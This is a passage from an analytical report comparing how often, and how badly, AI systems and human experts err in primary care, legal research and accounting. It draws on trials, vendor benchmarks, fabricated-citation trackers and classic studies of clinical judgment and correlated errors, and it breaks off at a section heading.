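Studies of written cases can't measure what happens to patients. The largest body of field evidence comes from Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma in medicine. AI Consult, a system based on GPT-4o, comments on the officers' notes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) dates the first version to February 2024 and the second to January 2025. Officers had to press a button to use the first version, while the second comments automatically.

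In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which officers used the first version. They judged that 99 percent of the AI's responses followed local guidelines, yet 7.8 percent contained a recommendation that could actively harm the patient. A response could evidently follow guidelines in general and still recommend the wrong drug or miss a diagnosis in a particular case.

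There were safety concerns about the officers' own first notes in 37 percent of visits. The AI's advice helped reduce a risk in 118 visits, more than the 67 in which harmful advice ended up in the final notes. But officers took bad advice more readily than good advice. They adopted 58 percent of the harmful recommendations at least in part, while only about a fifth of the risky first notes became safer. Follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

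Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested the second version in a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. In 2025 they assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it. Physicians reviewed 2,000 of the visits and rated the care higher when officers had AI. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high.

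Patients did not clearly do better with AI. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent of 4,654 in the group without AI. Failure included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering from a missed diagnosis. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with AI, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are consistent with a sizeable benefit or a slight harm. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or went to hospital. By one estimate, a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such rare events.

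The trial tested AI assistance rather than delegation, since the officers made every decision. Physicians reviewed 1,000 of the AI's most urgent warnings and judged 4.2 percent of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed only 19.5 percent of these warnings, and the reviewers thought most of the officers' decisions about whether to follow them were unjustified. Delegating the decisions might therefore have helped more patients, but the officers would have had no chance to stop the unsafe advice.

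Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) comes closer to delegation because it interviews patients itself. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 patients in Boston type their symptoms to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched every conversation live and never had to stop one, but supervisors interjected with three patients, once to rule out an emergency, once to clarify when to seek emergency care and once to correct a date.

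Eight weeks later, the researchers checked the charts of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 90 percent of them, and its first choice was right for 56 percent. Physicians who didn't know whether AMIE or the clinic's own clinicians had produced the diagnoses and treatment plans found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective.

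The quality and safety results agree here, but 98 patients are too few to establish that AMIE is as safe as a clinician. Although none of the 100 conversations had to be stopped, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could be as high as 3.6 percent. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health problems, so it included few of the cases in which triage errors do the most harm. The clinicians also received AMIE's transcript before the appointment, which may have made their diagnoses more like AMIE's. No patient received AMIE's treatment plan, so the study can't show what would have happened if someone had followed it.

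### When the better-rated work is safer

The size of the lead seems to matter for safety. In the Kenyan study, the models' lead on guidelines was two to two and a half times the standard deviation of the clinicians' scores. A gap that wide probably means many of the clinicians' answers lacked important steps, which makes advice both worse and more dangerous. In the poisoning study, DeepSeek's lead over the physicians was only a third of a standard deviation. A fuller list of alternative diagnoses can produce a lead that small without making the rest of the record safer.

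Two models can receive the same rating from experts but differ in how severe their errors are. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens* (Chase, Most and colleagues, 2025), seven pharmacists reviewed the drugs that four models from 2023 proposed for intensive care patients. The pharmacists' typical agreement with both Llama-2 and Claude-2 was 2 out of 5. They found more errors in Llama-2's proposals (325 against 246), but they saw a life-threatening recommendation in 57 percent of their reviews of Claude-2 and 29 percent of those of Llama-2. Choosing the top-rated model would have worked, since GPT-4 had the highest agreement and the fewest life-threatening recommendations. But neither the ratings nor the error counts would have shown that reviewers saw life-threatening recommendations more often from Claude-2 than from Llama-2.

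All these comparisons use averages, but a win rate counts individual choices. Neither Mwaniki and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues report how often the higher-rated of two answers to the same case was also the more harmful one. A clinic relying on a win rate needs that number, and both teams could calculate it from the ratings they already have.

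## What legal and accounting comparisons show

In legal work, a single mistake can make an otherwise good document useless. A claim filed a day after the time limit usually fails, however well the lawyer argued it. Judges also rely on lawyers to describe the law honestly, so a judge who finds that a cited case doesn't exist has reason to doubt the rest of the brief. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports on a New York attorney whose filings contained false citations from an AI system. A federal judge imposed case-terminating sanctions, which end a lawsuit without a trial, and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the AI use.

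A grader who averages over many features of a brief lets good arguments make up for a false citation. A judge doesn't have to.

### Lawyers and AI tools on seven tasks

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, published a comparison of legal AI products with lawyers in February 2025. As Vals AI's *Industry Reports* explains, large law firms supplied the questions and model answers. The baseline answers came from independent lawyers of average ability, who had two weeks to respond and believed they were working for an ordinary client. An AI judge checked whether each answer contained each of a list of required elements. On most tasks, the score is the percentage of these checks that an answer passed.

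| Task | Lawyers | Best AI tool | Weakest AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting clauses and figures | 71.1 | 75.1 | 64.0 |
| Answering questions about a document | 70.1 | 94.8 | 72.7 |
| Summarising documents | 50.3 | 77.2 | 58.9 |
| Amending contracts and explaining changes | 79.7 | 59.4 | 53.6 |
| Answering questions about court transcripts | 53.7 | 77.8 | 64.8 |
| Writing chronologies | 80.2 | 80.2 | 66.9 |
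| Researching company filings | 70.1 | 55.2 | (one tool only) |

The report's results table lists the best tool's score on contract changes as 65.0 percent, but the text lists it as 59.4 percent. The lower figure is probably right, because 41 of the task's 69 checks is 59.4 percent, and no whole number of checks out of 69 comes to 65.0 percent.

The AI tools did best on tasks where the answer was in a long document. None of the scores takes severity into account, although some errors were clearly more serious than others. One question was whether a contract could be terminated for breach. The lawyers correctly said yes but left out the cure period, the time a party sometimes gets to fix a breach. A client who relied on that answer and terminated immediately might have broken the contract himself. Every AI tool mentioned the cure period. The lawyers' omission counts the same in the scores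 as any other failed check in the task.

As with other rubrics, a false statement may not lower the score if no check covers it. Asked what had changed in a licence agreement, Harvey Assistant, the top scorer on five of the seven tasks, reported the one real change and many false ones. The lawyers found the new clause and briefly explained its effect. Someone using Harvey's answer would have had to check every supposed change against the agreement.

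### Two hundred research questions

Vals AI's follow-up *VLAIR* report, published in October 2025, tests legal research. Three specialised products, ChatGPT and lawyers with research experience answered 200 questions about US law. The lawyers could use any resource except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each answer without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy made up 50 percent of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40 percent, and clarity and form 10 percent.

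The AI products scored between 74 and 78 percent overall, and the lawyers scored 69 percent. The products' average beat the lawyers' score on 150 of the 200 questions, a win rate of 75 percent. Vals AI also reports the size of the wins, which most evaluators leave out. The AI products led by an average of 31 percentage points on the questions where they did better, and the lawyers led by an average of 9 points where they did better.

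Those margins don't fit the other results, although they would make the AI products an excellent choice under the break-even rule. A 31-point lead on three-quarters of the questions and a 9-point deficit on the rest would put the AI products about 21 points ahead overall (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9), but their actual lead was between 5 and 9 points. Either the margins describe a different set of comparisons or one of the figures is wrong.

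The lawyers also received fewer zeros, but this doesn't necessarily mean they made fewer serious errors, because the scoring guide gives zero for accuracy both to answers that are wrong in substance and to missing answers. A missing answer is usually less harmful, since the client will probably ask someone else, whereas they may act on a wrong one. In 25 of about 800 attempts, an AI product either returned nothing or reported that it couldn't find the right sources, so some of the zeros were fairly harmless.

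One question asked whether California law lets a buyer cancel a deal or claim triple damages if a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers understood that the question was about selling securities and scored 100 percent. The AI products scored between 3 and 80 percent because they thought it was about real estate or missed the right provisions. The lawyers also did badly on some questions. They scored 18 percent on whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over nonprofit organisations because they barely discussed the exceptions, while every AI product scored at least 80 percent.

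Under these weights, an answer that cites an invented case might still score above the lawyers' average. If points convert to percentages in proportion, a correct, well-written answer with the right sources scores 100 percent. Adding a citation that doesn't support the answer lowers the sources score from 3 points to 1, which takes off about 27 percentage points. If the graders deduct nothing for accuracy, the answer still scores 73 percent. A wrong answer that cites the right sources and reads well could score 50 percent.

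Vendors could also withdraw their products before publication. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results out of the report. The published scores may therefore overstate how well legal AI products perform as a group.

### Newer legal tests

A 2026 successor, Vals AI's *Immigration Bench*, grades models against expert rubrics instead of comparing them with lawyers. It has 262 questions of the kind that immigrants, employers and university advisers ask. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first, meeting 75.4 percent of the rubric items on average, but it met every item on only 26.3 percent of questions.

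Vals AI concludes that no model is good enough to trust with immigration guidance. That may be right, but the figures don't show that an immigrant would do better with an available lawyer. The lawyers in the first Vals study passed only half the checks when summarising documents, and immigration lawyers might leave out many rubric items too.

Models met 64.0 percent of the items on established law but only 7.3 percent of those on rules from 2025 and 2026. Even the best model with web search met only 43.1 percent of the items on recent rules. This pattern is dangerous because an answer based on last year's rule can be clear, well organised and correctly cited, and still lead someone to file the wrong form. The errors also recur across models. The 25 models together met about 93 percent of all items but only about 29 percent of those on recent rules, so asking several models would often not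 have helped.

Models are also better at explaining the law in general than at telling people where to get help. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* describes a November 2026 test in which 23 models met only 30 to 50 percent of the criteria for directing people to local services.

### Quality gains and invented law

Neither of the 2025 Vals reports gives a separate count of invented cases. *Hallucination-Free?*, a study by Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale, tested the legal research tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sold in 2024. It found that the tools "hallucinated" in 17 to 33 percent of responses, meaning that the response got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. Those rates are out of date because the models behind the tools have changed. In the October 2025 Vals study, specialised products averaged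 80 percent for accuracy, but the questions and definitions differed, so the two results can't show how much the tools have improved.

Randomised trials show more directly that the quality of work and the amount of invented material in it can change independently. In 2023, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently. In a follow-up study, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues had upper-level law students complete six tasks using no AI, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources before it answers.

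Both tools significantly improved the quality of the students' work. Productivity also rose on five of the six tasks, by about 38 to 115 percent with Vincent AI and 34 to 140 percent with o1-preview. Students using Vincent AI included about as much invented material as students working without AI. Students using o1-preview produced deeper analysis, but some of their work contained invented material. A firm that looked only at quality would have had little reason to prefer Vincent AI, although it carried less risk of invented material.

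The students in both trials remained responsible for the work and could correct what the AI wrote, so the trials measure how students perform with AI help. A firm that filed the tools' drafts without reading them could expect more invented material than the students handed in.

### Fabricated citations in court

Several people keep lists of cases in which fabricated citations reached a court. The best known is a worldwide database run by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris. In October 2025, Vals AI put the number of reported cases involving legal practitioners at over 370 worldwide. A year later, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the United Kingdom alone. Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the lawyers and self-represented litigants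 responsible had most often used chatbots.

The penalties for fabricated citations show how severe the error can be. In June 2026, a Canadian lawyer who had used them had to pay $31,150 in costs to the Law Society of Ontario, which regulates the province's lawyers. An expert in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) calls it the highest such figure from any Canadian court or tribunal.

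None of these counts is an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings lawyers and litigants have prepared with AI. If there were 100,000 such filings, about one in 270 led to one of the 370 reported cases; if there were 10 million, about one in 27,000 did. A rising count could mean that AI tools invent citations more often, that more people use the tools, or that judges check more citations.

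The numerator is incomplete too, because the list omits fabrications that nobody noticed. An invented case is relatively easy to expose because a search for it finds nothing, but someone has to read the decision to catch a false account of what a real case decided. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes filings with both kinds of error. A federal judge barred the attorney from the case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in legal costs.

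Opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look for such errors, as they did in the New York case. That safeguard may weaken as AI use spreads. Amir (2026) reports in *This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario* that a judge removed lawyers from a case after discovering that both sides had used AI.

The lists also can't show whether AI is worse than a lawyer working alone. Lawyers misquoted cases and cited overruled ones long before chatbots, and a fair comparison would count those errors in similar filings.

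### Twelve accountants and one model

The strongest result in favour of AI in accounting comes from Mercor, which sells evaluation work and expert-made data to AI companies and so has an interest in how people judge these systems. For *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026), Mercor hired 12 accountants to complete four simplified tasks from its own accounting benchmark. Each task involved closing a company's books at the end of a month, which meant finding the right numbers in its files, doing the calculations and delivering a table of results.

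The accountants scored about 37 percent on average, and their best attempt reached about 90 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 100 percent on all 20 of its attempts and finished each one in under ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but the model's perfect scores left no room for improvement.

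Barton calls the participants junior accountants, but all were licensed and they averaged about five and a half years' experience. Their low score doesn't mean they would get most of a real company's accounts wrong. The tasks began as attempts to stump AI models, and the requirements built on one another, so a single overlooked number could ruin the score. The people who wrote the tasks had expected a junior accountant to score 30 percent and a mid-level one 55. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and had never worked for the company.

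Claude made no errors on these four tasks, so severity doesn't affect the choice for them. But 20 perfect attempts provide little evidence about rare failures on other work, so it's unclear how far the result extends.

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in July on the full benchmark of 160 tasks, set in ten invented companies. Claude Fable 5 came first, meeting 56.4 percent of the criteria. No model completed more than 2.6 percent of the tasks perfectly in all eight attempts. On 93 of the tasks, no model ever produced a full solution.

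These tasks were longer and less clearly specified, and the researchers chose them partly because three leading models scored badly on them, so the figures don't describe ordinary bookkeeping. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* now gives a top score of 71.5 percent, but on a set of 100 tasks, so the rise from 56.4 percent may not all be progress.

Because the criteria have equal weight, the score can hide the most important error. One task was built around a law firm's accounting mistake. The firm had paid contract attorneys $23,500 for work on a client's case and booked the money as an expense instead of an asset. Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, found $2,950 of mislabelled costs but missed the $23,500 and concluded that the accounts needed no adjustment. It met 11 of the 24 criteria, or 46 percent. An attempt that found the $23,500 but failed on smaller points could get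 the same score and leave its user much better off.

The models' errors were mostly failures of judgment, in which they usually found the right documents but drew the wrong conclusion from them. Claude Fable 5, for example, treated a programme director's report as written permission from a donor and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. A reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would not have noticed the error.

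The benchmark also contains a real case in which wins and averages favor different models. Muse Spark fully solved 18 tasks that Claude Fable 5 never solved, while Fable fully solved 16 that Muse Spark never did. But Fable met more of the criteria on average, 56.4 percent to Muse Spark's 52.6 percent. An accounting firm might care more about the first comparison if it can only use finished work, and more about the second if its staff will complete the work.

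### The deadline Anna didn't ask about

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 50 tax assignments with a case in which a correct answer omits something important. Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024, plans to sell it, and asks whether closing in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. US homeowners can exclude up to $250,000 of gain from tax if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. An AI agent correctly tells her she would meet this requirement on either date.

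The answer didn't mention that she would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027. If a buyer pulled out and the sale slipped past that date, she could lose the exclusion. At a capital gains rate of 15 percent, losing all of it would cost her $37,500. Such a delay may be unlikely, but the answer could have warned her in one sentence. OpenAI's Astra left out the deadline in all five of its attempts, and Anthropic's Opus included it in all five.

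Surge AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, picked this case to show what its benchmark is for. The case is still a useful test of the metrics, but it doesn't show how often models omit such things or how many human tax advisers would have mentioned the deadline.

Astra's response would have passed a check on whether it answered Anna's question. A win rate might have reflected the omission if graders had compared Astra's response with one from Opus, because only Opus's would have mentioned the deadline. Astra could still have won against an adviser who had also forgotten the deadline.

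Even a rubric that listed the deadline might have let Astra pass. Surge AI passes any attempt that meets at least 95 percent of the criteria. If Anna's case had 25 criteria and Astra missed only the deadline warning, it would score 96 percent and pass. An attempt that missed only one criterion would pass on any task with 20 or more. The threshold is still hard to reach, since the leading model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes only 10.8 percent of the time.

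Severity weights would lower Astra's score from 96 percent to 50 if missing the deadline counted as a severe error with a weight of 24, as in NOHARM, and each of the other 24 criteria had a weight of 1. A critical-fail rule would fail all five of Astra's attempts. Both methods require a tax expert to decide in advance that Anna needs to know about August 2027, even though she didn't ask.

Astra made the same omission every time, so running it again wouldn't have exposed the problem, but a single answer from Opus would have. However, a second model can make the same mistake as the first. In one of Mercor's accounting tasks, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reported the floor area of a newly leased space as the total for the whole company.

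## How often and how badly human experts err

Astra's answer to Anna left out a deadline, but that is a reason to consult a human tax adviser only if advisers mention such deadlines more often than Astra does. Every severe-error rate should likewise be compared with the rate for the person who would otherwise do the work.

### Errors in diagnosis

Doctors have studied their own errors more closely than lawyers or accountants have. *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care* (Singh, Meyer and Thomas, 2014) bases its estimate on reviews of US patients' records. For *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, pairs of general practitioners reviewed records from 21 English practices. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* covers 347 hospital patients. *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error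 in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) combines published rates of missed diagnosis with national counts of disease.

| Group | Share with an error | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, outpatient care over one year | 5.1% | About 2.5% at risk of severe harm |
| English general practice consultations | 4.3% | 1.6%, moderate to severe |
| Hospital inpatients | 15% | 1.4%, major |
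| US patients with a dangerous vascular disease, infection or cancer | 11.1% | 4.4%, death or permanent disability |

Singh and colleagues used software to flag primary care visits that led within 14 days to an unplanned hospital stay or another unscheduled visit. Reviewers found errors in 20.9 percent of the visits before a hospital stay, 5.4 percent of those before another unscheduled visit, and 2.1 percent of ordinary visits. Ordinary visits account for about 80 percent of the estimated errors because they are so common, but that part of the estimate comes from 13 errors in 614 records. Because of chance variation in that count alone, the yearly error rate could be from about 3 to 8 percent. The same data give an error rate of about 2.4 percent per visit, which is better to compare with an AI's error rate per task.

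Newman-Toker and colleagues multiplied the number of Americans who develop each dangerous disease by the share whose doctors miss it or find it late. They estimate that these errors kill or permanently disable 795,000 people a year, with a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000. Doctors miss only 1.5 percent of heart attacks but 17.5 percent of strokes and 62.1 percent of spinal abscesses. The total leaves out harm from needless tests and treatment.

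Newman-Toker and colleagues put the risk of serious harm from misdiagnosis at under 0.1 percent per visit, which is low because most people who see a doctor don't have a dangerous disease. That figure isn't directly comparable with the best AI system's result on NOHARM, where its advice risked severe harm in 2.9 percent of cases. Newman-Toker and colleagues count harm that patients suffered, averaged over every kind of visit, while NOHARM counts harm that could follow from advice on cases hard enough to send to a specialist.

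Autopsies provide a partial check on such estimates. The figure of 795,000 includes 371,000 deaths, or 14.1 percent of all US deaths in 2014, but hospital autopsies suggest that misdiagnosis causes about 8.4 percent. When the researchers counted cases more strictly, their estimate fell to 549,000 serious harms and 9.8 percent of deaths. Both methods are imperfect, because doctors tend to request autopsies when a death puzzles them, and people reviewing records can't find a symptom that nobody wrote down.

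Experts disagree most about how many deaths misdiagnosis causes. In 2022 Newman-Toker's team reviewed emergency care for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality and estimated that misdiagnosis kills 0.2 percent of emergency patients. Emergency physicians' organisations called the review's conclusions misleading and incomplete in their *Multi-Organizational Letter Regarding AHRQ Report on Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (2022). ACEP Now's *An Incorrect Report on Emergency Department Diagnostic Errors* cites observational studies with death rates between zero and 0.0074 percent, at least 27 times lower, and concludes that nobody knows the true rate. Newman-Toker's team replied, in Relias Media's *ED Physicians Dispute Claims of High Diagnostic Error Rates*, that 0.2 percent of patients amounts to 6.7 percent of deaths linked to emergency care, which is within the range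 of 5.2 to 13 percent found in autopsy studies.

That range is so wide that a company could choose a human baseline that makes almost any AI system look safe or dangerous. A hospital would learn more by giving its own doctors and the AI the same cases and having the same reviewers rate the harm.

### Second readings

Radiology and pathology allow a more direct check, because a second expert can look at the same image or slide. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2017) gives an error rate of about 3 to 5 percent in everyday radiology and about 30 percent among abnormal images. Both rates can be right, because the first also counts normal images. If 120 of 1,000 scans are abnormal and radiologists miss something on 36 of them but make no other errors, they err on 30 percent of the abnormal scans and 3.6 percent of all scans.

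Disagreement is more common when the images are complicated. Abujudeh, Boland and colleagues (2010) had three experienced radiologists reread CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. The radiologists had major disagreements with a colleague's earlier report 26 percent of the time and with their own 32 percent of the time.

In 2015 Elmore and colleagues compared 115 pathologists' readings of breast biopsies with the consensus of three experts. The pathologists agreed with the experts on 96 percent of invasive cancers but on only 48 percent of biopsies showing atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer). *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites a study in which pathologists reread biopsies they had diagnosed months or more earlier. Their second diagnosis matched their first in 92 percent of invasive cancers and 53 percent of atypia cases.

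The researchers had deliberately included many difficult slides, so this result doesn't mean that half of all biopsy reports are unreliable. When Elmore's team adjusted for how often each diagnosis occurs in practice, they estimated in 2016 that the experts would confirm about 92 percent of pathologists' diagnoses. A pre-operative review of real cases, also cited in the biopsy imaging paper, found discrepancies in 403 of 4,950 cases, or about 8 percent, which matches the estimate almost exactly.

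A second reading measures disagreement rather than error. If two pathologists disagree, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. Two who agree can also both be wrong.

### Noise

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) define noise as unwanted variation between judgments that should be the same. They asked underwriters at an insurance company to set premiums for the same customers. Executives expected any two underwriters to differ by about 10 percent. The median difference was 55 percent of the pair's average, as when one underwriter quotes $9,500 and another quotes $16,700. For claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost, the difference was 43 percent. A customer's premium or claim estimate therefore depended partly on which employee happened to be assigned the file.

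Noise adds to the total error in a simple way:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors around that average. Suppose human underwriters set the right premium on average, but with a standard deviation of 30 percent, while an AI system sets every premium 10 percent too low. The mean squared error is 900 for the humans (0² + 30²) and 100 for the AI (10² + 0²), so the AI is much more accurate by this measure. But on 1,000 policies that should cost $10,000 each, the AI would undercharge by a total of $1 million. The humans' errors would roughly cancel in the total, but Kahneman and colleagues point out that such errors still cost the company money, because it loses customers it overcharges and loses money on those it undercharges.

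AI systems are noisy too. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested Doctorina, a medical AI, twice on 150 invented Polish primary care cases. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes Doctorina. In 17 of the 143 cases where both runs produced a valid diagnosis, the leading diagnosis was right in one run and wrong in the other. A hospital can at least measure this noise easily by running the same case many times, whereas a doctor who sees the same case twice may remember it.

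### How well experts know when they are wrong

An expert's errors do less harm if the expert can tell when a mistake is likely and asks for help. This requires calibration, which means that people's confidence matches how often they are right.

Meyer, Payne and colleagues (2013) gave 118 physicians two easier and two harder cases to diagnose online. The physicians diagnosed 55.3 percent of the easier cases correctly and 5.8 percent of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. More confident physicians also requested fewer additional tests. Four cases are too few to describe doctors in general, and a 7 on a ten-point scale may not mean a 70 percent chance of being right. Even so, the physicians' confidence was a poor guide to how much more often they were wrong on the harder cases.

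Lawyers also overestimate their chances. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked 481 American lawyers with a case heading for trial to name the minimum outcome they would consider a success and say how likely they were to achieve it. When the cases ended, 32 percent had met their goal, 24 percent had exceeded it and 44 percent had fallen short. More experienced lawyers were no better calibrated, and asking lawyers to think of reasons they might fail didn't improve their calibration.

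These were the lawyers' own cases and their own definitions of success, so unfamiliar material doesn't explain the result. A client may turn down a good settlement because a lawyer is too optimistic, and comparing written briefs would never reveal that error.

### Formulas and broken legs

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well clinicians and formulas predicted outcomes such as whether a student would succeed or a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas nearly always did as well as the clinicians or better.

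Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) collected 136 comparisons of formulas and clinicians from medicine and psychology. Formulas clearly did better in 63, clinicians in 8, and the two were about equal in 65. On average, the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate. Clinicians did relatively worse when the information included an interview.

One reason formulas can be more accurate than experts is that they always give the same answer for the same scores. Lewis Goldberg showed this in 1970 with 29 psychologists who had judged from test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each psychologist's own judgments, so it used no information that the psychologist lacked. The formula was still usually slightly more accurate than the psychologist, because it applied the same weights every time.

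The best-known objection to relying on formulas also comes from Meehl. Suppose a usually accurate formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Tuesday, but he breaks his leg on Monday. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the prediction. Experts can notice rare facts that the formula leaves out, and missing one may be the most harmful error. Grove and colleagues compared accuracy rather than harm, so a formula could be more accurate than experts in their comparison and still cause more harm.

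Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) replied that clinicians allowed to override a formula see too many exceptions, and that their mistaken overrides reduce accuracy more than the good ones improve it. Experts also miss real exceptions. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of a typical nodule, into lung scans that 24 radiologists were searching for nodules. Twenty of them didn't report it. The gorilla has no clinical importance, but the experiment shows how easily experts overlook something they aren't looking for.

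A language model falls between a formula and a human expert. It can take into account a broken leg mentioned in a patient's notes, which a formula with five inputs can't. But its judgments vary from run to run, and it can use only what someone has written down. The old studies are therefore good evidence against assuming that experts must be better, but weak evidence that a particular AI system is better at drafting a contract.

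### Errors that repeat

A tired doctor who misreads a dose usually harms one patient, but a model that misreads doses whenever the label uses a certain abbreviation may repeat the error in every clinic that uses the model.

Experts make partly different mistakes, so colleagues can often correct them. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, combined physicians' separate diagnoses of the same cases. Two physicians together were more accurate than one, and accuracy kept rising in groups of up to nine. Groups of nonspecialists even did better than individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own field. Pooling helped because the physicians did not all make the same mistakes.

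Repeated errors also make bad years much worse. Suppose workers handle n cases, each with probability p of a severe error, and ρ is the correlation between errors in any two cases. The standard deviation of the number of errors is

√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

With 10,000 cases a year and a 1 percent rate of severe error, the expected number of severe errors is 100. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 10, so nearly every year will have between 70 and 130. If the errors have a correlation of 0.01, the expected number is still 100, but the standard deviation rises to about 100, and a year with 300 severe errors would not be very surprising.

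Using several models helps less than it might, because different models often make the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random guessing. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when different companies had built them. People also fall for the same tempting wrong answers, but the study did not compare the models with people.

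*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found still closer agreement among 15 newer models. On multiple-choice questions, models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but the majority vote did not always select its answer.

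Majority voting helped somewhat, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that it doesn't help. The 15 models averaged 75 percent accuracy, and the vote beat 11 of them. But 15 independent voters with that accuracy would reach a correct majority about 98 percent of the time, so shared errors removed most of the potential gain from voting. Some of these shared errors came from the test itself, because a few of the hardest questions depended on documents the models hadn't received.

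In Nkansah and colleagues' study, Doctorina and four general models all gave the wrong leading diagnosis in 8 of the 150 cases. If their errors were independent, we would expect about 0.15 such cases. In seven of those eight cases, every physician who answered was also wrong. The cases were probably hard for anyone or had a debatable official answer, so the overlap doesn't show that the models share a blind spot that physicians don't have.

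*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. The contrast is probably exaggerated because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Under that definition, two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had never influenced each other.

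A person and a model may complement each other better than two models do. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined diagnoses from physicians and five models on 2,133 cases. Mixed groups did better than groups of only physicians or only models because people and models tended to make different errors. This supports pairing them but doesn't show that their errors are independent.

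*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that hospitals measure how often clinicians and a model err on the same cases before they adopt the model. In its invented example, clinicians are wrong in 9.5 percent of 1,000 cases, the model in 7.5 percent, and both in 1.5 percent. A hospital that assumed the errors were independent would expect both to be wrong in only 0.71 percent of cases (0.095 × 0.075), about half the rate in the example. Even if the errors were independent, a hospital that audited 1,000 cases would have only a 3 percent chance of showing that the overlap was acceptably small. With 20,000 cases, the chance would be 60 percent.

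One advantage of repeated errors is that developers can reproduce and correct them. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) turned 7,010 mistakes from medical conversations into test questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated 3,390 of them. Later versions of some models passed questions that earlier versions had failed. An update can correct an error for every user overnight, which is impossible with a bad habit shared by a thousand doctors, but it can also introduce a new error just as quickly.

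### The harm of refusing AI

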